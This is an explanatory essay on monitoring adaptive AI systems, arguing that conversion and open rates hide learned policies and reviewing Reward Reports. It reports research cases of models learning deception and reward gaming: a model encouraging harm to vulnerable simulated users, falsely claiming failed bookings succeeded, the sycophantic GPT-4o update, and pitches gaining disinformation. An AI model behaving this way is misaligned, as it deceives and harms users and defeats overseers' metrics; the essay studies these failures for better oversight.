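# Monitoring adaptive AI: reporting what a system has learned, not only its results

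## What an adaptive system learns, and what there is to monitor

An adaptive AI system changes its choices in response to feedback it receives after deployment. Shops use such systems to decide which email to send each customer, websites use them to choose which products and videos to show, and some companies retrain their chatbots and coding assistants on users' reactions. Operators mostly monitor these systems through outcome metrics, which summarize results, such as the share of emails that customers open or the share that lead to a purchase (the conversion rate). These metrics measure how well the system is doing, but they don't show the patterns it has learned from feedback and now acts on, which largely determine what it will do next week. A hypothesis report is a recurring account of these patterns that gives the evidence for each one, how the system uses it, and any change since the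 last report.

A system adapts when it changes its rule for reacting to circumstances, not merely when it reacts. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper on systems that learn by trial and error, illustrates the difference with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat turns on the furnace whenever the room is cold, and its rule never changes. A smart thermostat revises its rule when it checks how steady it has kept the temperature and then changes how quickly it turns on the furnace. This rule is called a policy, and it determines, usually with probabilities, which option the system picks in a given context. Monitoring an adaptive system means tracking a policy that nobody wrote by hand and that may differ from last month's.

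### One cycle of a contextual bandit

The contextual bandit is among the simplest adaptive systems. It is named after a gambler trying to find which of a slot machine's several arms pays best. In each round, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes it, the algorithm observes a context, picks an arm, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It then updates its estimates before the next round. *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018) reports that the software company HubSpot applied this method to email, treating the sending time as the arm, features of the email such as the sender's time zone as the context, and an open, click or reply as the reward.

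Take a shop whose system picks the subject line instead. It has two options, a plain line ("Our autumn range") and an urgent one ("Last chance, ends tonight"). The context is a single field that marks the customer as regular or lapsed. The reward is 1 if the customer buys something within 24 hours and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after some weeks the system stands as follows (the figures are invented):

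| Customer | Subject line | Estimated purchases per 1,000 emails | Chance that the system picks this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Plain | 12 | 90% |
| Regular | Urgent | 10 | 10% |
| Lapsed | Plain | 2 | 10% |
| Lapsed | Urgent | 4 | 90% |

When an email to a lapsed customer is due, the system reads the context, draws the urgent line, which had a 90% chance, and sends it. A day later the shop's records show whether the customer bought anything, and the system updates one estimate. If 4 of the 1,000 lapsed customers who had already received the urgent line had bought, a new purchase makes it 5 in 1,001, and the estimate rises from 4 to about 5 per 1,000. In a system this simple, the other three estimates don't change, because the shop never finds out what the same customer would have done with the plain line. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023)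 calls this partial feedback.

In the example above, one purchase moved an estimate by a quarter, and the invented rates are generous. Xu, Meisami and Tewari (2020), in *Decision Making Problems with Funnel Structure*, report that customers opened 10% of the emails in their setting, clicked in 0.4% and bought after 0.01%. At one purchase per 10,000 emails, a batch of 1,000 would most likely bring none. A system whose reward is a purchase can therefore send many emails based on very few purchases.

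The last two columns of the table belong to different parts of the system. *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits* (Maher, Gobbo and colleagues, 2024) describes a bandit as typically consisting of a reward model and a policy. The reward model holds the estimates, and the policy uses them to choose an option, which is not always the one with the highest estimate.

A system should send some regular customers the line with the lower estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows why with a small example. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy system tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher estimate. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its single trial. Its estimate is then 0, so the system never picks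 it again and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. For as long as it runs, the system receives 1/4 less reward per round than the better option would give on average.

The simplest solution is ε-greedy. With probability ε the system picks at random among all options, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimate. In the shop's table, ε is 0.2, so one email in five gets a random line. Half of those random picks are the line with the lower estimate, which therefore goes into 10% of the emails. But the system keeps trying options that are by now plainly worse. The upper confidence bound method is more selective. It adds to each estimate a margin that shrinks as the system tries the option more often, then picks the option with the highest total. The system therefore tries a lower-rated option only while that option's true rate might still be higher.

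Exploration makes single choices hard to interpret from outside. A regular customer may have received the urgent line through a random draw, which is one reason to record the chance the system gave to each choice (the logged probability). The shares are also only a partial guide to the estimates. Under ε-greedy, regular customers would get the same 90 to 10 split if the two estimates were 12 and 1 rather than 12 and 10, so a monitor needs both the shares and the estimates.

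### Four kinds of adaptive system

In a bandit, feedback can change a set of estimates after every reward. A recommender that a company retrains on its own logs changes only when it is retrained. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the loop: the system recommends an item, the user shows interest or does not, and the operator adds the result to the existing dataset and retrains the system on all of it. The data are partly the product of earlier recommendations, and an item that the old model never showed has little chance of being bought. In the simulated online shop of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), periodic retraining generally concentrated purchases on a small set of items, while users grew more alike under some recommenders but not others. The simulation shows that the loop alone can produce such effects, but not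 how large they are in a real shop.

Language models tuned on user feedback have no table of estimates to inspect. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has a model write responses to prompts, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. An update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thinks the new signal probably contributed, since users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Whatever the model had learned about pleasing people was spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which nobody can interpret directly. Researchers can, however, use tools such as sparse autoencoders to name patterns in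 a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

Some of these systems change several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Releasing a new version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the best policy is to show one only when p exceeds 25%. The system has no explicit estimate of p. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that the model forms one somewhere in its internal representations, and they rely on training to produce it.

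Other agents instead keep what they learn in written notes. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model reviews each finished episode of a game and rewrites a playbook of advice, which the game-playing agent reads during the next episode. Agentic Context Engineering, a method that *RIZZ* (2026) summarises, also leaves the model's weights unchanged and accumulates strategies in the text the model receives. Such notes are easy to read, but the agent may not follow them. *RIZZ* also cautions that a rule useful for one family of tasks may do harm in another.

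Real products mix these designs, so the first step is to find out which part learns. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health messages, compared several arrangements. In one, a bandit chose the type of message and learned from helpfulness ratings, while a language model that did not learn worded the message. In another, the language model did both jobs and kept no memory between interactions, so its messages were personal but the system was not adaptive. A further version included the earlier messages and ratings in the prompt, and any learning came from that history.

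When a bandit and a language model split the work, the bandit's part is easier to interpret and monitor, according to *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), although the paper did not measure this. The paper also notes that every message is newly worded, which complicates monitoring. If a language model wrote the shop's urgent lines, the estimate of 4 per 1,000 would be an average over many different lines, some of them perhaps not very urgent.

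### Outcome, objective, correlation, hypothesis, strategy

People who discuss what a system "has learned" often confuse several things. Suppose the shop emails 10,000 regular and 10,000 lapsed customers under the policy in the table, and they buy at exactly the estimated rates. The outcome is 156 purchases, or 7.8 per 1,000 emails.

The objective is whatever the reward measures, which in the shop is purchases within 24 hours. A later purchase earns nothing, while one that the customer returns after a week, or would have made without any email, earns as much as any other. The shop presumably wants customers who keep buying for years, but the reward is the system's only information about what the shop wants. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the GPT‑4o update, where it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

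A correlation is a regularity in the records, whether or not the system acts on it. Of the shop's 10,000 emails with plain subject lines, 110 led to a purchase, more than twice as many as the 46 from its 10,000 urgent ones. But the policy caused most of that gap by sending the urgent line mainly to lapsed customers, who seldom buy. The system compares the two lines within each type of customer and doesn't use the overall figure. An analyst who mistook the overall figure for something the system had learned would conclude that it favors plain lines for lapsed customers, when it has learned that urgent lines work better for them.

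In monitoring, a hypothesis is a regularity the system acts on, stated so that it predicts the system's next choices. For example, the shop's system acts on the hypothesis that lapsed customers are more likely to buy within 24 hours after an urgent line than after a plain one. This hypothesis predicts that the next lapsed customer will probably get the urgent line, and that the system's preference will weaken or flip if its estimate for the plain line becomes the higher of the two.

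The strategy is how the system acts on its hypotheses, including which options it gives to whom and how often. Here the system uses the urgent line for 90% of lapsed customers and the plain line for 90% of regular ones. With ε at 0.02, the same hypotheses would make both shares 99%, so the strategy can change while the hypotheses stay the same.

A learned strategy can also surprise the people who set the objective. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding model that learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. The implicit hypothesis behind this strategy was that asking a question on a risky task brings more reward than attempting the task.

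### Hypotheses in a system that holds numbers

The shop's system contains four numbers and a rule for using them, but no sentence about lapsed customers. Researchers in the field use words like "belief" loosely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, refers to a bandit's "internal belief state" about the reward function, meaning the algorithm's estimates so far. The term doesn't imply that the algorithm has a mind. When we say that such a system holds a hypothesis, we are claiming that a sentence predicts its choices and would keep predicting them as the evidence changed.

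A sentence about what the system has learned fails this standard if it wrongly predicts the next batch, even if it sounds right or fits past emails. But several sentences can pass at once. The urgent line in the example also mentions a deadline, so "lapsed customers respond to urgency" and "lapsed customers respond to deadlines" predict the same choices as long as the system has only these two lines. The system stores only a label for each option, not either idea. Someone would have to add a line that is urgent but has no deadline to tell the two apart. Until then, the report should say which line lapsed customers respond to, without claiming to know why.

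A hypothesis can be true of the system without being true of the customers. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* marks this distinction by writing f̂ for the system's estimate of an option's reward and f* for the true average. The table confirms that the system rates the urgent line higher for lapsed customers, which is a statement about f̂. The evidence that lapsed customers buy more after the urgent line, which is a statement about f*, is thin. Of the 10,000 emails to lapsed customers, 1,000 had the plain line, with 2 purchases, and 9,000 had the urgent line, with 36. The difference is 2 purchases per 1,000 emails, with a standard error of roughly 1.6, so chance could easily account for it. The system acts on the difference anyway. In the greedy example, the system wrongly rates the better option at 0 and acts on that estimate for ever.

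A hypothesis about customers can also be true at first and later become false, so a claim about them needs a date. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a video site where a celebrity's face in the thumbnail at first predicts clicks. Once the recommender favours such thumbnails, makers of poor videos add them too, and the correlation fades. Urgent subject lines may well lose their effect in the same way if lapsed customers receive one every week. The standard theory of contextual bandits excludes such changes by assuming that the stream of contexts is independent of the system's actions and that rewards are drawn from a fixed distribution.

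A monitor who confuses whether a report is true of the system with whether the system's hypothesis is true of customers will fix the wrong thing. Suppose a report attributes the urgency hypothesis to the shop's system. If the system still sends most lapsed customers the plain line, the report is wrong and someone has to redo the analysis. If the system does favour the urgent line but lapsed customers don't buy more because of it, the report is accurate and the shop has to change the system.

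## Why open and conversion rates do not show what a system is optimising for

The shop could not detect either problem from its overall conversion rate, because very different policies can produce the same rate. Let R be the share of regular customers who get the urgent subject line, and L the share of lapsed customers who get it. At the rates in the table, regular customers make 12 − 2R purchases per 1,000 emails and lapsed customers make 2 + 2L. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is the average of the two, 7 − R + L.

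The shop's system has R at 0.1 and L at 0.9, which gives 7.8 purchases per 1,000 emails. Systems with R at 0 and L at 0.8, or R at 0.2 and L at 1, also get 7.8. The policies that lead to a rate of 7.0 differ even more. They include sending everyone the plain line, sending everyone the urgent line, and tossing a coin to choose the line for each customer.

Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because no amount of this kind of data could determine R and L. Ten million emails would give the shop a more exact conversion rate, but many pairs of R and L would still fit it. A real system may have dozens of customer fields and options, and therefore far more unknown shares, but a conversion rate gives only one equation for all of them.

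The rate also depends on who the customers are. If lapsed customers grew from 50% to 60% of the shop's list, the rate would fall from 7.8 to 7.0 under the same policy. An operator who saw only the rate might conclude that the system no longer distinguished between the two types of customer. Policies with equal rates today may also have different rates next month. If customers tire of urgent lines, sales will fall in the system that sends everyone the urgent line but not in the one that sends everyone the plain line.

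### Finding buyers and persuading them

Suppose two systems each choose 10,000 customers from a long list and email them, and each gets 500 purchases, a conversion rate of 5%. Of the first system's buyers, 450 would have bought without the email, compared with 200 of the second's. The incremental effect of the emails is therefore 50 purchases for the first system and 300 for the second. The first system has learned to find customers who were already going to buy, while the second has learned to persuade customers to buy, but a dashboard of conversion rates would show the same figure for both.

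A reward that counts purchases also gives the two systems the same score. The average customer chosen by the buyer-finding system has a 4.5% chance of buying without an email, and the email adds half a percentage point. The average customer chosen by the persuading system has a 2% chance, and the email adds 3 points. The total is 5% in both cases, and a system that learns only from the purchases of people it emailed can estimate only that total. If likely buyers are easy to recognize, for instance because they have left goods in an online basket, such a system may well settle on emailing them.

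Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe the same effect in advertising. They imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants". Poets buy more often without seeing the ad than Quants do after seeing it, but the ad changes the behaviour of Quants more. An algorithm that shows the ad mainly to Poets therefore gets a higher conversion rate than one that picks people at random, even though the ad causes fewer additional purchases.

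Comparing customers who got an email with those who didn't is even more misleading. If 1% of the customers the buyer-finding system didn't email make a purchase, its emails seem to add 4 percentage points, eight times their real effect. Most of that gap exists because the system chose customers who were already more likely to buy.

### Opens without a reader

Open rates have a more basic defect, since many recorded opens involve no reader. Email software usually counts an open when the recipient's mail program downloads an image from the message. In September 2021 Apple introduced Mail Privacy Protection, which aims to stop senders from learning whether and when someone opens a message, according to Twilio SendGrid's *Understanding Apple Mail Privacy Protection and Open Events*. The feature loads the images in advance through an intermediate server. Customer.io's *Email client metrics* therefore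 warns that open rates will overstate engagement for senders with many recipients who use it.

Sender, an email software company, puts Apple Mail at about 49% of all email opens in 2026. Pinpointe, another vendor, says preloading now inflates roughly half of reported opens, citing data from the email company Litmus. Both figures come from marketing pages and deserve some caution. Apple's share of opens also overstates its share of readers, because it includes automatic opens.

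The distortion hides changes in readership as well as its level. Suppose half of 10,000 recipients have the protection switched on, the software counts every email to them as opened, and 20% of people in both halves read the message. The dashboard shows 6,000 opens, or 60%, although only 2,000 people read it. If a better subject line then raises readership by half, to 30%, the reported open rate rises only from 60% to 65%.

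Vendors correct for this in incompatible ways. Optimizely's *Apple Mail Privacy Protection* says the company discards automatic opens and counts an Apple Mail user as having opened an email only after a click. It warns that this makes groups of supposed non-openers unreliable. Adobe instead estimates the missing opens by applying the open rate among people with real opens to those with only automatic ones. This estimate is accurate only if both groups read at the same rate. An Adobe employee described the method in *Significant Change in Email Opens* (BrandonFa6, 2026), replying to a customer whose reported opens had changed, apparently without any change in how people read their email.

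An adaptive system that uses opens as its reward will learn from these errors. With uncorrected opens, every subject line looks excellent among Apple Mail users, so their feedback can't help the system choose between lines. With Optimizely's filter, the same people look unresponsive. If the system also chose whom to email, it could learn to favour Apple Mail users in the first case and avoid them in the second, because of how their mail software affects recorded opens. HubSpot's system for choosing sending times, which researchers described in 2018, used opens as one of its rewards, so a modern copy would face this problem.

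Measuring revenue instead is a common remedy, but it can also fail to distinguish the buyer-finding system from the persuading one. *The AI email metric most teams are tracking wrong*, from the newsletter I Am AI, recommends revenue per recipient, and Apple's feature doesn't affect purchases. But if all customers spend the same amount, the two systems have identical revenue per recipient, although one adds six times as many sales as the other.

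### What averages hide

An average over all users can also hide a strategy that the system uses on very few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most of these users rewarded sound advice, but 2%, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage this 2% while still giving appropriate advice to everyone else.

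Even if the model had given harmful advice to all of these vulnerable users, the harm rate averaged over all users would have risen by only two percentage points. Standard public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the harm either, since the trained model scored the same as the original. Other language models could recognize the encouragement as harmful, but only when they judged conversations like those in training, with the vulnerable users included.

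These experiments show that such targeting is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they instructed a language model to play users who would reward bad advice. Real users may reward it less consistently. Still, a company that looks only at average satisfaction could not tell whether its system was targeting users in this way.

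A system may also reach some groups less often than others. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths and wanted men and women to see it equally. The manuscript reports that the ad ran in 191 countries and that the algorithm showed it to over 20% more men than women, with the widest gap among people aged 25 to 54.

According to the Lazaridis Institute's summary of the research, the algorithm showed such ads to fewer women because of price. Other advertisers compete to reach young women, which makes their views more expensive, so an algorithm that buys the cheapest views buys fewer of theirs. The summary reports that the cause was neither the algorithm learning that women click on such ads less nor a difference in how much women use social media.

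The price differences could be tiny. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click on Facebook cost around 12 cents for both sexes, with women's clicks costing a small fraction of a cent more. On Google, according to Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021), the prices were 19 cents for men and 20 cents for women, and men saw the ad about 38,000 times and women about 29,000 times. On Twitter, women saw the ad more often, about 66,000 times compared with 52,000 for men, though women's views again cost more.

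An advertiser who tracked clicks per dollar would have seen nothing wrong, since the algorithm was saving money. A breakdown by sex would have shown the gap but not its cause, since an algorithm can produce the same 20% gap by avoiding women either because ads shown to them cost more or because of their clicking habits.

### Tests whose versions reach different people

A/B tests on advertising platforms are often misleading, though many operators trust them more than dashboards because they compare two versions directly. The platform randomly decides which version each user is eligible to see, but its delivery algorithm then chooses, separately for each version, which eligible users see it. The two versions can therefore reach different kinds of users, which researchers call divergent delivery.

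In the summer of 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. Their 14 ads reached 96,150 people aged 18 to 40, of whom 50.2% were women. The audience was 52.2% female for ads for a domestic violence officer that pictured mostly women, and 47.4% female for ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. These gaps are modest, but sex was one of the few characteristics the platform reported, and it chose viewers by many others that the experimenters couldn't see.

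Such imbalances can make the better ad look worse. In another example with Poets and Quants, Braun and Schwartz compare an ad built on words with one built on numbers. The words ad has an incremental effect of 12 (in arbitrary units) among Poets and 31 among Quants, while the numbers ad has effects of 8 and 29, so the words ad does better with both groups. But the algorithm sends the numbers ad to an audience that is 74% Quants and the words ad to one that is only 42% Quants. The average effect is therefore about 24 for the numbers ad and 20 for the words ad. An experimenter who sees only these averages will pick the weaker ad and may also use its message on posters and flyers.

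Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. In 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms, they compared the audiences for different ad versions on 86 characteristics, most of them taken from the numerical profile Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

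Four of the five authors work for Meta, and they defend divergent delivery as intentional. An advertiser who will run the winning ad through the same algorithm wants to know how each ad performs with the audience the algorithm finds for it, and the test measures that. This is a fair defence if the advertiser only has to choose an ad, but the test doesn't show which message persuades people. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) objects mainly to presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments.

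Burtch and colleagues also found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving every version the same budget, bidding, targeting and placement settings. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the researchers' strictest criteria. Those three showed no imbalance, and neither did 17 others they found over two years.

The shop's email system diverges in the same way when it sends urgent subject lines mostly to lapsed customers, which is why plain lines had the higher overall conversion rate. Unlike an advertiser, however, the shop owns its system, so it can record which customer fields the system used.

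### Effects that arrive after the measurement

The shop's 24-hour reward leaves out other later effects besides returned goods. It doesn't fall when a customer gets annoyed and unsubscribes after the fifth urgent email. It also counts purchases that an email only brought forward. If an email prompts someone to buy on Tuesday instead of Friday, the shop records a gain on Tuesday even though it has sold nothing extra by the weekend.

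Williams and colleagues built a simple version of this problem into another simulation. A user asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the model before they could find out that the booking had failed, and they gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which was harder to detect.

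In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update that flattered users. OpenAI later explained that before the release, its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results.

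The A/B test's metrics could hardly have revealed the problem. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product among the metrics it uses in such tests. The update had added the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. A model that learns to please people in the moment will do well on a test of whether it does so, and the good result could therefore mean that the answers had improved or that the model had become better at flattery. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

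The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the company's early assessment, and outsiders can't verify it. Its account does show that OpenAI gave more weight to favourable test figures than to the doubts of people who had read the answers.

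### The same gain by different means

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured both how well a system succeeded and some of the ways it did so. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities said which they preferred and why. In the method called text feedback, the model then trained on the winning message and learned to predict the audience's reasons.

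El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new material. They also had GPT-4o check each message for problems, such as product claims that the description didn't support. The table gives results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Type of problem | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
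|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The two social media rows matter most for monitoring. Both models became more popular with the audience, but Qwen's posts contained disinformation almost three times as often as before, while Llama's contained it less often. An operator who saw only the rise in engagement could not have known whether disinformation had become more or less common. The individual messages are more informative. In one sales example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the pitch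 praised the case's soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

El and Zou draw a stronger conclusion, that competition for an audience consistently erodes honesty, but their evidence for it is mixed. The increase for Llama's sales pitches is about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain is for Llama and the rise is for Qwen trained with a different method. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, win rates, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

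The gains in persuasion look more solid. El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches from the original and trained Llama models, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Customers who had bought the watch case and found that it wasn't silicone might have answered differently.

### What holdout groups and longer windows repair

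Operators could use better metrics. With a holdout group, for instance, they can measure how many purchases would have happened anyway. The system chooses customers as usual, and the operator withholds the email from a random sample of them and compares the two groups. Meta's lift tests work this way. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 of these tests and found that the groups were comparable in practice, with only 0.16% of the differences between groups exceeding 0.2 standard deviations.

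A holdout would distinguish the buyer-finding system from the persuading one. With 10,000 customers in each group, the estimated effect would be about 3 percentage points for the persuading system, with a standard error of 0.26, and about 0.5 points for the buyer-finding system, with a standard error of 0.3. The shop could not be sure that the buyer-finding system's emails had any effect, but it would know which system to keep.

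Even with holdouts, a comparison between two ads can mix the effect of their content with the effect of the algorithm's choice of audience. Braun and Schwartz point out that each ad's holdout measures its effect on the people the algorithm chose for that ad, who may differ from the people it chose for the other.

Longer windows catch returned goods and purchases that an email only brought forward, provided that the holdout runs equally long. But they delay the evidence. A product that changes several times a day, like the code-suggestion model in Cursor, could go through hundreds of versions before a 90-day result came in, and the result would describe a mixture of them. Breaking results down by group also helps, as do measures that the system isn't trained on, such as the oversight metrics in Gilbert and colleagues' reward reports. However, somebody has to think of the right group or measure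 beforehand, and OpenAI added its deployment test for sycophancy only after the failure.

Even perfect versions of these metrics would not solve the identification problem. The system that sends every customer the plain line and the one that sends every customer the urgent line email the same people, so a holdout subtracts the same number of purchases from each. Since their conversion rates were equal, their incremental effects are equal too. A longer window changes the totals, but policies can tie over 90 days as easily as over one. Similarly, the persuading system might have produced its 300 extra purchases with well-timed reminders or with false claims about silicone, and both would count as persuasion in a holdout test.

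The shop could learn more by recording which line it sent to each type of customer. With two types and two lines, that record would show the system's whole policy, but the shop would then be monitoring the system's choices as well as their results. Larger systems make too many kinds of choice to fit in a simple table, and a language model may never write the same message twice.

Even a complete record of a system's choices may not show why it made them, and the remedy depends on the reason. In Lambrecht and Tucker's case, an advertiser who knew only that fewer women had seen the ad might have blamed biased click data and tried to correct it. The algorithm would still have shown the ad to fewer women, because women cost more to reach.

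## Deciding what the report must say

An operator who reads a hypothesis report can leave the system alone, remove one of its options, forbid a strategy, change the reward or run a test. Each decision depends on different information, so the report should include what the operator needs for each one.

Before leaving the system alone, the reader needs to know what it will do next, how many customers that affects and what has changed since the last report. A shop considering dropping its urgent subject line needs an estimate of the sales it would lose, which the bandit interface of Maher and colleagues provides. A decision to forbid a strategy may not depend on whether the strategy works. An operator who found a chatbot encouraging vulnerable users to do harm, as the simulated therapist of Williams and colleagues did, wouldn't wait for more precise figures but would need to know exactly which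 users were at risk.

Before changing the reward, the reader has to compare what it counts with what the organization wants. The shop's reward, for instance, counts goods that customers later return. Before running a test, the reader needs to know how uncertain the current evidence is and which result would change the shop's decision.

### Reward Reports

Researchers have already designed a format for documenting the reward, called a Reward Report. The policy paper by Gilbert and colleagues proposed it in February 2022, mainly for regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) then published a full template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They thought model cards, the short documents that developers publish about a trained model and its test results, were inadequate for systems that keep changing. Even a series of cards would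 not record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it or what evidence would prove them wrong.

The format is based on a distinction between three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, the system uses a fixed policy to react to what it observes, as when the shop's system detects that a customer has lapsed and picks a line. Behaviour feedback changes the policy, as when purchases alter the system's estimates. Exogenous feedback changes the world around the system. For example, lapsed customers may tire of urgent lines, or rival shops may copy the lines.

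The distinction helps a reader interpret a change. If the shop suddenly sends more urgent lines, more lapsed customers may have joined its list while the policy stayed the same, or the system may have revised its estimates. The system has learned something only in the second case. If the urgent line stops selling because the system has sent it to customers too often, retraining the system on last year's data won't help.

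The template has six sections:

1. *System details* covers who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact.
2. *Optimization intent* covers the goal, the reasons for using a learning system rather than fixed rules, the metrics, and known ways in which similar systems have exploited their rewards.
3. *Institutional interface* lists the people and organizations that the system affects and explains how they can contest its decisions.
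4. *Implementation* covers the reward formula, the measurements behind it, the data and the retraining schedule.
5. *Evaluation* contains the results of tests and any unexpected behaviour after release.
6. *System maintenance* contains a schedule for revisiting the report, a list of events that should prompt an earlier update, and a changelog.

In the second section, designers have to separate performance metrics from oversight metrics. Performance metrics are the ones in the reward and any others the designers use to tune the system. Oversight metrics stay outside the reward, and designers must explain why they left them out and why someone should still watch them. In the shop, purchases within 24 hours are a performance metric, while returns and unsubscribes could be oversight metrics. The user ratings in OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT‑4o update were performance metrics in this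 sense.

The changelog records each update, its date and the reason for it in light of earlier reports. Gilbert and colleagues call it the key difference between Reward Reports and other machine learning documentation. An organization can also use it to compare what it expected of a change with what happened.

### A chatbot and a traffic controller

Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve using feedback from the public. They wrote its Reward Report from Meta's published documents and from their correspondence with the chatbot's team.

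Even the chatbot's objective was hard to determine. The section on intent lists keeping up a conversation, incorporating feedback, and some mixture of the two within safety limits, and it notes that Meta might reorder these goals after release. The performance metrics are thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and the output of several safety classifiers. The implementation section, however, defines the reward as minimizing safety risk. The oversight metrics include users' ratings and the share of unsafe messages, which overlap heavily with the performance metrics. Because these sections don't make the reward clear, a reader who wanted to change it would first need clarification from Meta.

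The evaluation section is more useful. Users of the largest version reacted positively to only 4% of its messages, and marked about 1% as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical or incorrect. The Reward Report reasonably infers that people may react only to very good or very bad messages. The chatbot could therefore be much worse than its feedback suggests, and Meta planned to train it on that feedback.

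The maintenance section contains little because Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt retraining, and BlenderBot 3 had received no updates by January 2023. The changelog contains advice to designers and a description of a separate Meta model, but no changes to the chatbot.

An appendix shows a changelog in use, although the deployment is imaginary. A controller advises self-driving cars near a freeway exit in California on speed and lanes, in order to prevent stop-and-go traffic. With the values in the report, its reward at each moment is

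r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0),

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the target speed, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car follows half a second behind another, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05 = 19.95. Driving that close costs the controller only as much as slowing the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. A collision costs far more, because it ends the simulation and all further reward. An engineer who disliked this trade-off could spot it in the formula and change the 0.1.

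According to the changelog, the controller earned less reward on the road than in simulation. A technical review found that the simulated 500-metre stretch was too short for traffic waves to form, so the designers lengthened it to 800 metres. The changelog records the mistake and its repair well, but neither it nor the formula describes how the controller learned to drive. The controller might slow cars early or steer them away from the merging lane, and a regulator could well object to only one of these habits.

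### What the format leaves out

People write a Reward Report entirely from what they know of the design and the test results. The template has room for a learned pattern, since designers can describe unexpected behaviour or explain how far outsiders can understand the policy, but it has no procedure for extracting a pattern from the policy. The shop could fill in all six sections accurately without finding out that its system sends most lapsed customers the urgent line.

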